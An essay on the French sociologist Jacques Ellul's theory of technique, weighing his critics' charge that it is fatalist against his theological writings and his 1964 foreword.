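# Jacques Ellul on technique and hope, and whether his theory is fatalist

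## Who Ellul was and what the charge of fatalism means

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French law professor, sociologist and Protestant lay theologian. In his most famous book, *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that modern societies no longer control their own technical development. He did not expect better laws, wiser governments or a political revolution to restore that control. As a Christian, he believed people could still be free, but only through God. When readers asked him for a solution, he refused to give one, and many of them concluded that he was a fatalist. The label has persisted for decades, despite objections from readers who know his theology.

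Ellul grew up poor in Bordeaux, the only child of an art teacher and a foreign-born father who lost his job after the crash of 1929. A course in political economy in 1930 led him to read Marx's *Capital*. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a set of interviews for Canadian radio, he recalled his shock at finding an explanation of why his father had no work. He never joined a Marxist party, because the socialists he met wanted careers and the communists wanted to recite the party line. He also found nothing in Marx about death or love, and the Bible had more to offer him on both. He became a Christian in 1932 and then joined the French Reformed Church. He refused to give up either Marx or the Bible, or to limit each to separate subjects, and lived with the contradiction between them.

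The Vichy regime dismissed Ellul from his university post in 1940. He had told a group of students from Alsace not to go home, where the Germans would draft them, and one of the students reported him. Officials then noticed that his father was a foreigner. Ellul moved his family to Martres, a village near Bordeaux, where he grew potatoes, raised sheep and worked with the Resistance. According to *Ellul Jacques*, his entry at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, he warned a Jewish family named Hertz in 1943 that they faced arrest, gave them false papers and escorted them to a pastor who hid them. The memorial named him Righteous Among the Nations in 2001. Ellul called joining the Resistance "necessity, not virtue". He had no job, and the Germans had arrested his father and might arrest his wife.

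Ellul spent six months in the Bordeaux city administration after the Liberation, according to the dates in Chastenet's *Biography of Jacques Ellul (1912–94)*. His time in politics convinced him that politicians are powerless against bureaucracy. He taught at Bordeaux until he retired in 1980. He also wrote some fifty books and almost a thousand articles, and spent years doing local work for the church, delinquent teenagers and the Aquitaine coast.

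### Two series of books

Ellul's books fall into two series, and Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, counts about thirty books in each. The sociological books cover subjects such as technology, politics, propaganda and revolution, and Rognon finds no mention of the Bible or of Ellul's faith in any of them. The theological books contain biblical commentary and Christian ethics, and they constantly refer to the technological society. Goddard, in *Jacques Ellul's Theological Writings*, points to a few books, such as *The New Demons*, that combine the two kinds of work, but agrees that someone who read Ellul on technology or the state would get no hint that he was a Christian.

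Ellul meant each of his sociological studies to have a theological counterpart that stood in tension with it. He called this arrangement a "composition in counterpoint" and sometimes spoke of all his books as chapters of a single long one. But he didn't mark the pairs on the covers, and even specialists match them differently. Rognon pairs *The Technological Society* with *The Ethics of Freedom*, while Goddard pairs it with *The Meaning of the City*.

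English readers had a particular problem because *The Technological Society* reached them years before some of Ellul's theological books. The French public mostly ignored it when it came out, but the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to American colleagues, and the 1964 translation made Ellul famous in the United States. *The Meaning of the City* did not appear in English until 1970, and *The Ethics of Freedom* not until 1976. That year a reviewer, in Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul*, still had to explain that the author of *The Technological Society* had been publishing theology all along.

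Matlack (2014) notes in *Confronting the Technological Society* that publishers have put substantially more of Ellul's theological books into English than his sociological ones, so a shortage of translations can't be the whole explanation. The theology was available, but most critics of the famous book didn't read it alongside. Ellul complained in a 1981 essay that "no one is using my studies in correlation with one another". Chastenet adds that, of all his books, Ellul was proudest of *Hope in Time of Abandonment*, which belongs to the theological series.

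These are the works that matter most for the argument over fatalism:

| Book | French edition | English edition | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence in the Modern World* (first translated as *The Presence of the Kingdom*) | 1948 | 1951 | Theological |
| *The Technological Society* | 1954 | 1964 | Sociological |
| *The Political Illusion* | 1965 | 1967 | Sociological |
| *The Meaning of the City* | 1975 | 1970 | Theological |
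| *Hope in Time of Abandonment* | 1972 | 1973 | Theological |
| *The Ethics of Freedom* | 1973–74 | 1976 | Theological |
| *The Technological System* | 1977 | 1980 | Sociological |
| *The Technological Bluff* | 1988 | 1990 | Sociological |
| *Theology and Technique* (posthumous) | 2014 | 2024 | Theological |

*Presence in the Modern World* came out six years before *The Technological Society*, and Ellul had the plan for both series in mind when he wrote it. These dates rule out the defence against the charge of fatalism that he wrote a gloomy book in middle age and found hope later. In 1981 he told the newspaper *Le Monde* that he described "a world with no exit" but was convinced that God accompanies man through history, and he held both views for his whole career.

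The critics may still have been right. If a work of sociology contains the claim that there is no way out, readers can fairly judge that claim as sociology, and a separate book about God may or may not correct it.

### What technique means

Ellul's central term, technique, covers far more than machines. In a note to the English edition of *The Technological Society*, he defined it as all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". He meant efficiency for a given stage of development, so the term refers to the best methods anyone has worked out so far.

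Matlack offers standardized testing in American schools as an example. It fits well with Willem Vanderburg's account of the technical approach. Vanderburg, an engineer who did four and a half years of postdoctoral work with Ellul and wrote the prefaces to *Perspectives on Our Age*, says that people study an activity, build a model of it, find the conditions under which the model performs best, and then rearrange the activity to match. In a school, officials decide which skills they can measure, write a test for those skills, look for the lessons that raise scores, and rebuild the timetable around those lessons. They could do all of this with pencils and paper, and the computer that marks the answer sheets is a minor part of the process.

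Matlack worries that once the test exists, teachers, parents and pupils all concentrate on raising scores and stop asking what schooling is for. Laws, test publishers, scoring systems and statisticians accumulate around the test, and no family or teacher controls them. *Technique and Control* (2026) similarly applies Ellul's term "technique" to bureaucracy, advertising, public relations and economic planning, as well as to physical technologies.

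Machines have a special place in Ellul's theory because he saw the machine as the ideal that technique tends toward. Early industrial machines fitted badly into society. Technique was the work of adapting society to them, such as building housing around factories and, later, planning traffic for dense cities. Technique therefore extends beyond machines to include all the organizing that lets people live and work at a machine's pace.

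French *technique* has no neat English equivalent. Vanderburg noticed that translators of Ellul's sociological books tended to keep "technique", while translators of his theological books wrote "technology". Even readers of both series in English could easily have missed that Ellul was writing about the same thing.

The breadth of Ellul's definition matters a great deal for the charge of fatalism. Suppose some parents campaign against the tests and hire a polling firm to find out which slogan works best. By Ellul's definition, they are using technique too. If every effective method counts as technique, it is hard to say what effective resistance to technique would look like. Ellul also had other reasons for thinking that technique as a whole had slipped out of human control, including that each technical advance creates a need for more.

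### Fatalism, determinism and pessimism

Ellul's critics have not been careful with their labels. They accuse him of different things, and one accusation could be true while the others are false. Matlack quotes the historian Christopher Lasch, who in 1970 objected to Ellul's "technological determinism" and the bleakness of his pessimism. A reviewer in 1971 complained that Ellul left man no hope of escape. The title of a 1994 article, *Technological Pessimism*, classes him as a pessimist. Matlack, who is on Ellul's side, concedes that the book sinks at times into "angsty fatalism".

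Fatalism here means the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. The classic illustration is an ancient puzzle called the idle argument, which Uzquiano sets out in *Fatalism*. Either it is true now that you will recover from your illness, or it is true now that you will not. If it is true that you will, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If it is true that you won't, a doctor will make no difference, so in either case there is no point in calling one.

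The argument is bad, and the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus gave the standard reply to it. It may be true that you will recover precisely because you are going to call the doctor, and without the call you might not recover. The premises shift from "this will happen" to "this will happen regardless", and only the second claim is fatalist.

Academic philosophers often mean something else by the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines it as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. On that definition, your call to the doctor might well save your life, but you could not have failed to make it. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), on the Blog of the APA, goes further. It rejects the idea that fatalism means human action is ineffectual, and argues that the mark of fatalism is that it makes no reference to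 causes. That may be the better definition for logic. But Ellul's critics object that he tells people acting is useless, not that he is mistaken about the truth of statements about the future, so the everyday sense is the one to test him against.

Determinism is the view that prior causes fix what happens. It differs from fatalism because those causes can include human choices. In the same patient's case, her upbringing made her anxious about her health, the anxiety made her phone the doctor, and the doctor's drugs cured her. A determinist can hold that every step was inevitable and still say that the phone call contributed to her recovery.

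When Ellul is called a fatalist, the word mostly refers to the claim that technique fixes the course of social change. Matlack picks out Ellul's example of automation in industry and the armed forces. Ellul thought that technical possibility drove the process and that economic and political considerations came afterwards, even though managers and generals appear to have weighed them before deciding to automate. The managers and generals did choose, in some sense, but Ellul didn't think their choices explained very much.

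This kind of determinism can come close to fatalism in practice. If people could change course, but technique has shaped them so thoroughly that they never will, the result looks the same as it would if fatalism were true. But the determinist is predicting how people will behave, and they could prove the prediction wrong by behaving differently. A strict fatalist holds that behaving differently wouldn't change the outcome.

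Pessimism, the expectation that things will probably go badly, is a weaker position than either. A doctor who gives a patient a one in ten chance of survival is pessimistic about the case, but may still start treatment because of that chance. You can also believe that technology runs on its own without being gloomy about it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, describes technology as autonomous in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, and Matlack lists him among the techno-utopians who like the idea. So whether Ellul was gloomy or cheerful does not settle whether he was a fatalist.

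### Three questions inside one charge

Even once the word is defined, "Ellul is a fatalist" can mean at least three things. One is that he claims in his writing that nothing can change the outcome. Readers can settle that by reading his work, including the qualifications he makes and his theological books.

The charge of fatalism can also be a claim about Ellul's theory, whatever he said about it himself, because a theory can have implications that its author rejects. An economist might sincerely insist that government policy can end a recession while using a model in which no policy has any effect. The issue is whether Ellul's account of technique allows for any action that changes its course. If only an act of God can do so, he has denied that the future is closed, but it remains unclear what human beings contribute to the change.

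The complaint can also be that Ellul makes his readers give up. That is a psychological claim, and we can't test it by examining his intentions or the logic of his theory. Vanderburg is an encouraging case. As a doctoral student in engineering, he read a chapter and a half of *The Technological Society* and was stunned to find in it a description of how his own mind worked. He went on to work with Ellul, and then taught the material to students for twenty-five years. But one enthusiast is weak evidence, and the sample is biased because discouraged readers do not usually go on to write prefaces for Ellul.

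The three questions may have different answers. A doctor can accurately tell a patient that a treatment sometimes works, and the patient can still conclude that death is certain and stop taking the pills. Conversely, plenty of Marxists thought the revolution was inevitable and worked themselves to exhaustion to bring it about. Ellul may never have asserted fatalism, but he may have built a theory that implies it and still inspired some of his readers to fight for the coastline.

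## Why Ellul thought society could not steer technique

Ellul makes most of this argument in one long chapter of *The Technological Society*, where he lists seven characteristics of modern technique. He covers rationality and artificiality only briefly, because other writers had already discussed them. The other five are automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. Roughly, people adopt the most efficient method without really choosing it, and each new method leads to more. The methods depend on one another so heavily that nobody can drop only the bad ones, and they spread into every country and every part of life. By then no government, church or public has an independent position from which to direct technique as a whole, which is what Ellul means by autonomy.

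### From efficiency to autonomy

Ellul thinks that once engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have nothing left to choose, just as nobody's preferences affect whether four is greater than three. He calls this automatism. In his view, the person in charge only approves the result, and a machine could do that job.

People can still refuse to adopt a technique, but Ellul thinks they will lose to those who adopt it. A government facing enemy propaganda can appeal to culture or religion, but he expects the appeal to fail, so the government will end up making its own propaganda. This is probably the strongest step in his argument, because competition alone is enough to explain it. For example, a mill owner who hates power looms will still buy them if a competing mill has them.

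Ellul's comparison of technical choice to arithmetic is weaker. A factory has output, costs, breakdowns and injured workers, and someone has to decide which of them to count. Ellul's own examples include industries that gathered production into huge plants and then dispersed it again, and others that gave up some output per head for steadier production. He says people in such cases had found the old method less efficient "from another point of view", but a manager can't use efficiency to decide which point of view to take.

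Ellul also knew that businesses sometimes hold technique back. They bought patents for new machines and never built them, or bought working machines and destroyed them, as happened at England's largest glass factory in 1933. Drawing on Marx and the American economist Thorstein Veblen, he concluded that capitalism could not keep up with technical progress and that automatism would crush it. Seventy years later, the Soviet Union has collapsed and capitalism has survived, even though business owners put profit ahead of using the most efficient machines.

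Ellul uses the idea of self-augmentation to explain why technique keeps growing. His simple example is the English textile industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they needed more yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use it up. Another example is the waste-disposal unit in the kitchen sink, which makes housework easier but pollutes rivers, so engineers have to find a way to get oxygen back into the water.

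Ellul draws two laws from cases like these. The first is that technical progress within a given civilization doesn't go backwards. The second is that it tends to grow geometrically, because techniques combine. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Most of those pairs are useless, so these numbers show how much room there is for growth but are a poor guide to its speed. Ellul applies the laws only to technique as a whole, and admits that any particular technique can run into a barrier.

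Ellul argues that people can't control the growth of technique because individuals no longer matter to it. By 1939, he says, researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point in splitting the atom. If one team had given up, another would have succeeded. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people are powerless when they act together. Voters decide an election, even though any one of them can stay at home without changing the result.

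His argument also depends on the new problems being about as bad as the old ones, because otherwise self-augmentation might simply be progress. He says that the side effects of each fix are "no less disastrous" than the ones it removed, but he never measures or compares the harms. Cities that built sewers later needed treatment plants, which need power, chemicals and trained staff, but running those plants is a much smaller problem than cholera.

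Ellul used the unity of technique, which his translator calls "monism", to argue that a technique is already a way of using something, with its own rules. He was answering the popular view that techniques are fine in themselves and people only need to use them well. A driver who runs over his neighbours is committing a crime, not making a technical use of the car. The police are a better example. To be sure of catching criminals, they have to know about everyone, and in 1951 a French prefect of police described files on anybody who had ever come under suspicion, even where there had been no legal case. Ellul thought such surveillance would spread without any wicked intentions, because better policing needs better information.

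Techniques in very different fields are also linked. In Brazil, planters cleared forest for sugar cane, the rivers turned into torrents, and the topsoil washed away. To prevent this elsewhere, the conservationist William Vogt wanted states to move people off fragile land and dictate what farmers could grow. By Ellul's figures, between 20 and 40 million people in Latin America were living on land that nobody should have been farming. So repairing the damage from an agricultural technique would require administrative and police techniques. Ellul tells the whole history of industry this way, from machines to banks and railways, then to crowded cities, town planning, cinema, the modern state and finally propaganda. Each step makes sense as history, but one plausible account of what happened can't establish that the sequence was necessary, as he presents it.

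Ellul thought technique was universal, which left society no position outside it from which to steer. This universalism is partly geographical. When France built an oil port at Lavera, it had to follow the specifications of international tankers of more than 30,000 tons. Without such a port, small boats had to unload the tankers, which added about three dollars to the cost of every ton of crude. Ellul treats this as a case where the French had no choice, but a country could pay the extra three dollars a ton if it cared enough about something else.

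Ellul also argued that technique absorbs activities that look like alternatives to it, including art, religion and protest. For example, a frustrated reader picks up one of Henry Miller's novels, finds his urge to revolt beautifully expressed, and goes back to work. Ellul thought political movements have the same effect on a larger scale. If he is right, even opposition helps keep technical society stable.

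Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous. He says that it drives social, political and economic change, and that none of these directs it. The one exception to its autonomy is that engineers still have to obey the laws of physics and biology. In his view, a moral conversion of the technicians wouldn't help, because they would merely stop being good technicians. State intervention wouldn't help either. If a government acts out of sentiment or theory, he thinks it will achieve nothing or do harm, and if it acts effectively, it is using political technique, so two techniques are then at work.

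The problem is the word "effectively". Suppose a ministry bans a pesticide, inspectors enforce the ban, and farmers stop spraying. Ellul would count this as one technique acting on another, not as society steering technique, even though the people who wanted the pesticide gone got what they wanted.

### The bomb and the reactor

Ellul develops the claim about inseparable uses most fully with atomic energy. He argues that scientists could not have given the world atomic power without the bomb, because the bomb is the simplest application of atomic energy. To run a power station, engineers must solve every problem the bomb involves and several more. He cites a 1958 lecture in Paris by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Britain's experience of generating nuclear electricity between 1955 and 1960. In his view, anyone who supports atomic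 research must therefore accept that the bomb comes before the power station. Whoever has the bomb will also be led to use it, because people use every technique as soon as it is available. He quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

Ellul gets the physics wrong in an important way. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, and the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb came from reactors, so that bomb depended on the reactor. Useful electricity did come after the bomb, as Ellul says, but in good part because governments were funding the research for a war. Canada and Japan later built nuclear power stations without building bombs of their own, although Ellul could answer that they drew on knowledge from other countries' weapons programmes.

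Ellul more or less concedes that atomic research depended on state money. He writes that state action was "certainly the deciding factor in atomic research", and that if governments had not wanted a weapon, they would not have paid, and all atomic research, peaceful and military, would have stopped. He means this to show that the two uses can't be separated, but it also means that governments could have stopped both. A choice between funding all the research and stopping it is a crude form of control, but it is still control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technique develops independently of politics. At most, Ellul has argued that if a state funds atomic research, a bomb will follow.

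Ellul could have made a better argument from his own remarks about rivals. With several countries at nearly the same point in 1939, a government that refused to fund the work would have had to trust all the others to refuse too, and nobody was going to trust Germany. That explains the bomb without doubtful claims about reactors, but it makes the outcome depend on a particular rivalry, and rivalries can change. No state used another nuclear weapon in war during the almost forty-nine years Ellul lived after Nagasaki, which counts against his claim that people use whatever they have.

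### The ways out that Ellul rejected

Ellul begins the book's very short last chapter by calling it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world now taking shape. He then reviews the solutions others had proposed.

Technicians wanted to manage old techniques by building new ones, which Ellul calls techniques of the second degree. His main example is "thinking machines", the early computers, which might stand between people and surroundings that had become too complicated for them. These techniques help people cope by adding another layer, which people must then manage too. For example, a bank with too many accounts for its clerks to handle buys a computer, and then it needs programmers and can't open when the computer breaks down.

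Humanists wanted people to regain control through moral or spiritual growth. Ellul names the philosophers Henri Bergson and Emmanuel Mounier, and says that such hopes have no chance of influencing technical evolution. He barely argues the point here, relying on his earlier chain of reasoning that efficient methods prevail over good intentions, so any gap in that reasoning also weakens his case against the humanists.

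Ellul carefully considered the proposal to calculate a purpose for technique. Planners who want to direct technique towards human needs have to state those needs in a form that technicians can use. So they measure the needs and leave out whatever they can't measure. The writer Jacques Aventur had proposed man's "biological reality" as the only reference point for classifying needs. Ellul expected planners who thought this way to end up reshaping people to fit the measurements. School testing goes wrong in much the same way, because scores take the place of education.

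Ellul illustrated this with predictions for the year 2000 that American and Russian scientists gave the magazine *L'Express* in 1960. One specialist expected to be able to make people feel happy without any real reason. Ellul asked why anyone would then bother with all the promised comfort, hygiene and food. The scientists also foresaw wholly synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction. He asked how anyone would persuade people to stop having children in the usual way, and where a billion and a half redundant farmers would go. He thought only a worldwide dictatorship could bring about these changes.

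These questions and the warning about measurement are fair, but the warning applies to only one way of setting goals. A parliament, for example, can ban child labour in mines without first calculating the sum of human needs.

Ellul wrote *The Political Illusion* (1965) against the hope that a parliament could steer technique. The book drew on his months in Bordeaux's city government, which, as Matlack notes, had convinced him that political action can't change society. A large part of the reason is that politicians depend on experts. A minister who can't answer a question about public finance consults specialists, and hardly anyone challenges what they tell him. Voters can throw the minister out, but his successor inherits the same officials and advice. Ellul thought this was plainest in communist countries and increasingly true of democracies.

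Ellul's account fits the experience of new governments that discover how little they can do. It fits less well when experts disagree, as economists often do, because somebody then has to decide which experts to believe. Governments with access to much the same engineers have also settled on very different energy policies.

In *The Technological System* (1977), in a section headed "The Absence of Feedback", Ellul gave another reason to doubt that the problems technique causes would be corrected. A thermostat provides feedback in the engineer's sense, because a room that gets too hot causes the heating to switch off. In the earlier book, Ellul had quoted a description of an automatic pilot that uses each deviation from its course to correct the course. He denied that the technical system as a whole corrects itself in this way, because when a technique causes trouble, people add another technique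 to deal with it, and the first one carries on.

*Technique and Control* quotes a passage from the same book that compares technical progress to a machine with its engine at the back. Existing tools, skills and ideas, rather than any goal, drive progress forward, and problems that ought to slow it down help keep it going.

Whether this lack of feedback is alarming depends on who counts as part of the system. A car has no feedback about whether it is going to the right town, but its driver does. Ellul has to show that courts, voters and campaigners can't steer technique as a driver steers a car, and to do that he relies on the autonomy of technique, the claim he was supposed to be supporting. In the same book he also makes a large concession, that society contains many systems besides the technical one and that nobody can seriously maintain that the technical system and society have become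 the same thing.

### Whether the theory explains too much

Critics noticed early on that it was hard to think of anything Ellul would accept as evidence against him. Matlack collects their complaints. A sociologist reviewing *The Technological Society* said nobody could falsify its thesis because it was largely true by definition. A 1964 article in the *New York Review of Books* said the book contained no factual information. In 1984 the philosopher of technology Albert Borgmann objected that Ellul used technology to explain everything but left technology itself unexplained.

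The complaint about facts is unfair. Ellul reports that a tabulating machine can add and print 45,000 numbers an hour, against 1,500 for a trained employee, and he gives hundreds of details like it. But many facts don't make a theory testable, and the reviewer who said "true by definition" had a point. If people abandon a technique, Ellul says they replaced it with another. If India and Greenland go on looking different, technicians have adapted their methods to local conditions. If writers and activists rebel, they are letting off steam, and if the state intervenes successfully, it has used political technique. Any of these answers might be right in a particular case, but together they leave almost nothing a society could do that would count as steering.

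Borgmann's objection is only partly right. Ellul does say what technique is, and he explains why it took off when it did by listing five conditions that came together around the nineteenth century, including a growing population and the weakening of old social ties and taboos. But he doesn't make clear where technique gets its power now, beyond the fact that many people want efficient results and compete to get them. In his introduction to *The Technological Society*, the translator John Wilkinson defended Ellul for describing technique without offering causal mechanisms, and pointed out that modern physics often does the same. That defense works for physics because its equations predict measurements, but Ellul's account doesn't predict anything nearly so definite.

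The technology critic Evgeny Morozov made a more practical objection in 2013. He wanted people to stop talking about "Technology" with a capital T and look at how different technologies help or harm us. This is surely right for most decisions, since an official deciding what to do about DDT, for example, needs to know about that particular chemical.

The best reply is that Ellul was looking for something the official would miss. Matlack compares the concept of technique to a trail map, which is useful because it leaves out most of the landscape. A school test, a police file and an oil port have very little in common as objects, but in each case people worked out the most effective method, rearranged other things around it, and then found it difficult to go back. Someone who studied them one at a time, as Morozov recommends, might never see the resemblance. On this reading, the wilder claims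 are exaggerations that show where technique would lead if nobody departed from it. The foreword gives this reading some support, since Ellul describes his forecast there as an extrapolation that events might prove false.

Matlack admits that it is sometimes unclear whether Ellul is describing society as it is or following an idea to its logical end, and he thinks this may be the book's worst weakness. The ambiguity matters because the two readings need different evidence. A shared pattern also doesn't prove that there is a single force nobody can resist. All rivers run downhill, for example, but they are separate rivers and people can dam them.

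*Technique and Control*, by the sociologist Frank Elwell, is the most recent full treatment of Ellul's sociology. It keeps Ellul's pattern but gives it less force. Elwell reads technique as a version of what Max Weber called rationalization, in which calculation about means and ends displaces custom, values and feeling as a reason for acting. He divides technique into physical technology, organization and a habit of mind, and describes how each strengthens the others. This is an improvement because a historian can check whether a particular machine led to a particular kind of organization, or the other way round.

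Elwell's modern example of autonomy is the social media feed. The software adjusts itself to what users click on, and it often favours sensational material because that keeps them on the site. No editor has to choose any of it. But as *Technique and Control* also says, the program's goal is to maximise clicks or time on the site, which brings in advertising revenue. The company that set this goal could have set a different one, although it might then have lost users to a company that kept the original goal.

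Elwell says Ellul tends to play down the role of companies and governments in driving innovation, though he grants that Ellul acknowledges it. The American military paid for an early electronic computer because it needed artillery calculations during the Second World War, and it later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Corporate elites have promoted some techniques and blocked others that threatened their interests. Elwell also thinks Ellul neglected the environment, even though shortages of energy and raw materials have pushed societies into new techniques throughout history. Such shortages give technical change a cause outside technique, which Ellul's theory badly needs.

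Ellul and Elwell disagree most about social movements. Ellul thought that trade unions had become bureaucracies whose main function was to fit workers into the industrial system. Elwell accepts that modern movements are technical organizations, with offices, publicity and expert staff, but still regards them as the only force capable of changing the long-term trend. The unions did win better pay and conditions. Ellul could fairly say that they left the logic of the factory unchanged, but a worker whose day had been cut from twelve hours to eight might reasonably think that people had steered technique to some extent.

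## Whether the theory is fatalist: the critics and Ellul's reply

Critics were objecting to Ellul's argument before most English speakers could read it. In March 1962, about two dozen experts met in Santa Barbara, California, for a week-long conference on technology. Ellul stayed at home but sent a long essay that summarised *The Technological Society*. The editor of the conference papers wrote that people had to put technology under the control of reason to avoid disaster. Ellul denied in his essay that people could still do this, even if they managed to govern particular technologies.

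Matlack reports that Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ong was objecting to Ellul's claim that technique is autonomous, since Frankenstein's monster has a will of its own. Matlack also reports that Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar, joked that Ellul was gloomy because he had grown up on printed paper, while optimists like himself had grown up among wood shavings and brass filings. The joke accuses Ellul of pessimism but doesn't answer his argument, because someone who has spent his life building technology can still be wrong about whether society can control it.

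Later critics accused Ellul of more than pessimism. Lasch, writing only about Ellul's sociological books, added the charge of determinism. The 1971 reviewer came closest to accusing Ellul of fatalism itself.

Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology, is a harder case because he shared much of Ellul's diagnosis. In *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), he described modern society as a "megamachine" that had made people its parts. But he ended the book by promising that people could leave it as soon as they chose to. If he was right, the machine's power depends on people's belief in it, and Ellul was wrong to treat that power as a property of technique. Mumford didn't think leaving would be easy, though. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes his warning that mankind would need "something like a spontaneous religious conversion", which isn't obviously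 more likely than anything Ellul was waiting for.

In *Questioning Technology* (1999), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg sorted theories of technology by whether they hold that technology is neutral and whether they hold that people can control it. He grouped Ellul with Martin Heidegger among those who deny both. Feenberg agreed that technology isn't neutral but thought that people could redesign it. One of his favourite examples was Minitel, the French network of home terminals. The telephone authority intended it for looking up information, but users turned it into a way of chatting with strangers. Feenberg's objection to determinism works well against anyone who thinks engineers' plans settle how people will live, but Ellul could reply that the new use gave the French more technique than the planners had intended.

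Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, worried about how such theories affect people who believe them, though he wasn't writing about Ellul in particular. In a passage that Winner quotes, he called the idea of man as the captive of his weapons "self-defeating" because it limits our ability to do anything about them. He said that people may be captives, but only of other people.

Winner gives an example of how the idea can help someone with something to hide. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg court that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from destroying mankind. Winner doesn't accept this as an excuse, but he is struck by how many people found it intelligible.

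### What Winner thought the critics had missed

Winner took Ellul's side on the main point, although he had many complaints of his own. He noticed that writers on modernization tended to contradict themselves. They insisted that people were in charge, pointing to inventors such as James Watt and to governments that passed laws and gave subsidies, but then described a process nobody could stop. Clark Kerr, a scholar of industrial development, wrote that industrialization would sweep away most pre-industrial societies by the middle of the twenty-first century, and called the change both successful and "irreversible". Ellul's determinism looks less eccentric beside Kerr's, and I suspect readers objected to it more because Ellul disliked where things were going.

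According to Winner, Ellul and similar critics never denied that people could be free, but said they weren't using their freedom when it came to technical change. Such change may not follow a strict chain of cause and effect, Winner writes, but "it might as well be doing so". He calls Ellul's position an "ironic determinism" because people enter the process voluntarily. For example, most of the physicists racing to split the atom in 1939 had chosen their work freely, but none of them could have stopped the race by dropping out.

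Winner also warns that people often refute things Ellul never said. Ellul knew that the United States had a science policy and that officials funded some research and turned down the rest. He claimed that such choices make no significant difference to techniques taken as a whole. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. This is a good counterexample to Ellul's claim that people use every technique they have. But Austria later built a coal-fired station nearby, so Ellul could give his usual answer that one technique had replaced another.

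Winner's sharpest criticism is of theories in which technology evolves as living species do. He finds some of this thinking in Ellul, and quotes a passage in which Ellul compares technical creation to fate because people take less and less part in it. Winner says such theorists start with categories that leave out free, conscious human beings, so they shouldn't be surprised when they look for man and find almost nothing. The same objection applies to Ellul's main defence of himself.

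### The foreword of 1964

Ellul replied to the charges in a foreword dated January 1964, written for the American edition nearly two years after the Santa Barbara conference. His 1954 preface for French readers had said little more on the subject than that worshippers of technique would find the book pessimistic and haters of technique would find it optimistic.

In the foreword, Ellul addresses the three labels in turn. He denies being a pessimist by nature or by doctrine, though according to a later essay in The New Atlantis, he once told an interviewer that he was "by nature rather pessimistic". He asks anyone who thinks him a pessimist to say which of his facts are false. The challenge is fair, but a reader could accept every fact in the book and still doubt his forecast.

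On determinism, Ellul explains that he is studying large groups and major trends. He doesn't deny that individuals act, or that they may have some inner freedom. But he says their acts don't show up at this level of analysis and do not "here and now" influence social, political or economic mechanisms. He believes in a collective reality that exists independently of individuals, a premise Winner traces to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim.

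Studying people in bulk is normal. An insurer can forecast next year's road deaths without knowing who will die, and without denying that drivers steer their cars. But that total comes from the actions of individual drivers, and it would fall if they all slowed down. Ellul can't defend himself in quite the same way, because he says that society is not the sum of individual actions. He also writes, a page or so later, that individual decisions "could modify the course of social development", which is hard to square with their having no influence. Perhaps the words "here and now" reconcile the two statements: individuals have no influence today, but they might have some later if enough of them changed their minds. If Ellul leaves individual decisions out of his analysis because they are invisible at that level, he also can't treat their absence as a discovery about society, which is Winner's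 objection again.

Ellul does not hold the mistaken view, often attributed to him, that our ancestors were free and technique enslaved us. He says that taboos and rites constrained primitive man, and that modern people are not more determined, only "differently determined". For Ellul, freedom is the act of overcoming whatever determines you, so even a thoroughly conditioned person has the chance to be free.

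Ellul answers the charge of fatalism by arguing that technique becomes unstoppable because people give up. If each of us abandons responsibility for values, settles for comfort and success, and never considers making a stand, then everything will happen as he describes, and "the determinants will be transformed into inevitabilities". The patient in the idle argument makes the same mistake when he doesn't call a doctor because he thinks his fate is already settled, and he may die as a result. Speer blamed technology to shift responsibility away from himself, whereas Ellul tells his readers that the responsibility is theirs.

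He calls his forecast a probability that events may prove false, and lists three developments that could upset it:

- a general war so destructive that no technological society survives it
- a growing number of people who become fully aware of the threat and decide to assert their freedom by changing the course of events
- an intervention by God, which would save human freedom by changing the direction of history or human nature

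He then compares himself to a doctor whose prediction about a disease may prove wrong because God works a miracle, the patient's constitution rallies unexpectedly, or a man with tuberculosis dies of a heart attack. The heart attack corresponds to the war in his list. People don't want to escape technique through a nuclear war and can't arrange for God to intervene, so the second possibility is the only one they could do anything about.

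Ellul made the same reply more plainly in an interview with David Menninger, which David Gill quotes at length in *Jacques Ellul*. Ellul said he had described how things would develop "as long as man does nothing". People who decided to act would have few ways to intervene, but they could still change the course of social evolution. "It's not a question of metaphysical fatalism," he said. In his 1981 essay on dialectic, which Matlack quotes, he went so far as to say that human life has no meaning if there is no chance of changing anything.

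The critics are wrong about what Ellul himself claimed. He said that the outcome depends on whether people act, which is not fatalism. The word "metaphysical" is a careful one, though. It rules out a future that is fixed whatever anyone does, but people could still be free in principle and never manage to use that freedom.

### How often people would meet the condition

In the foreword, Ellul forecasts both what will happen if nobody resists and what will probably happen, without keeping the two separate. A doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment is making only the first kind of forecast, and may expect the patient to be treated and recover. To get from the first to the second, Ellul needs some idea of how likely resistance is, but he says that he can't assess this because there are no facts on which to base a projection. He still calls his outcome the most likely one, which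 makes sense only if he thinks resistance is unlikely.

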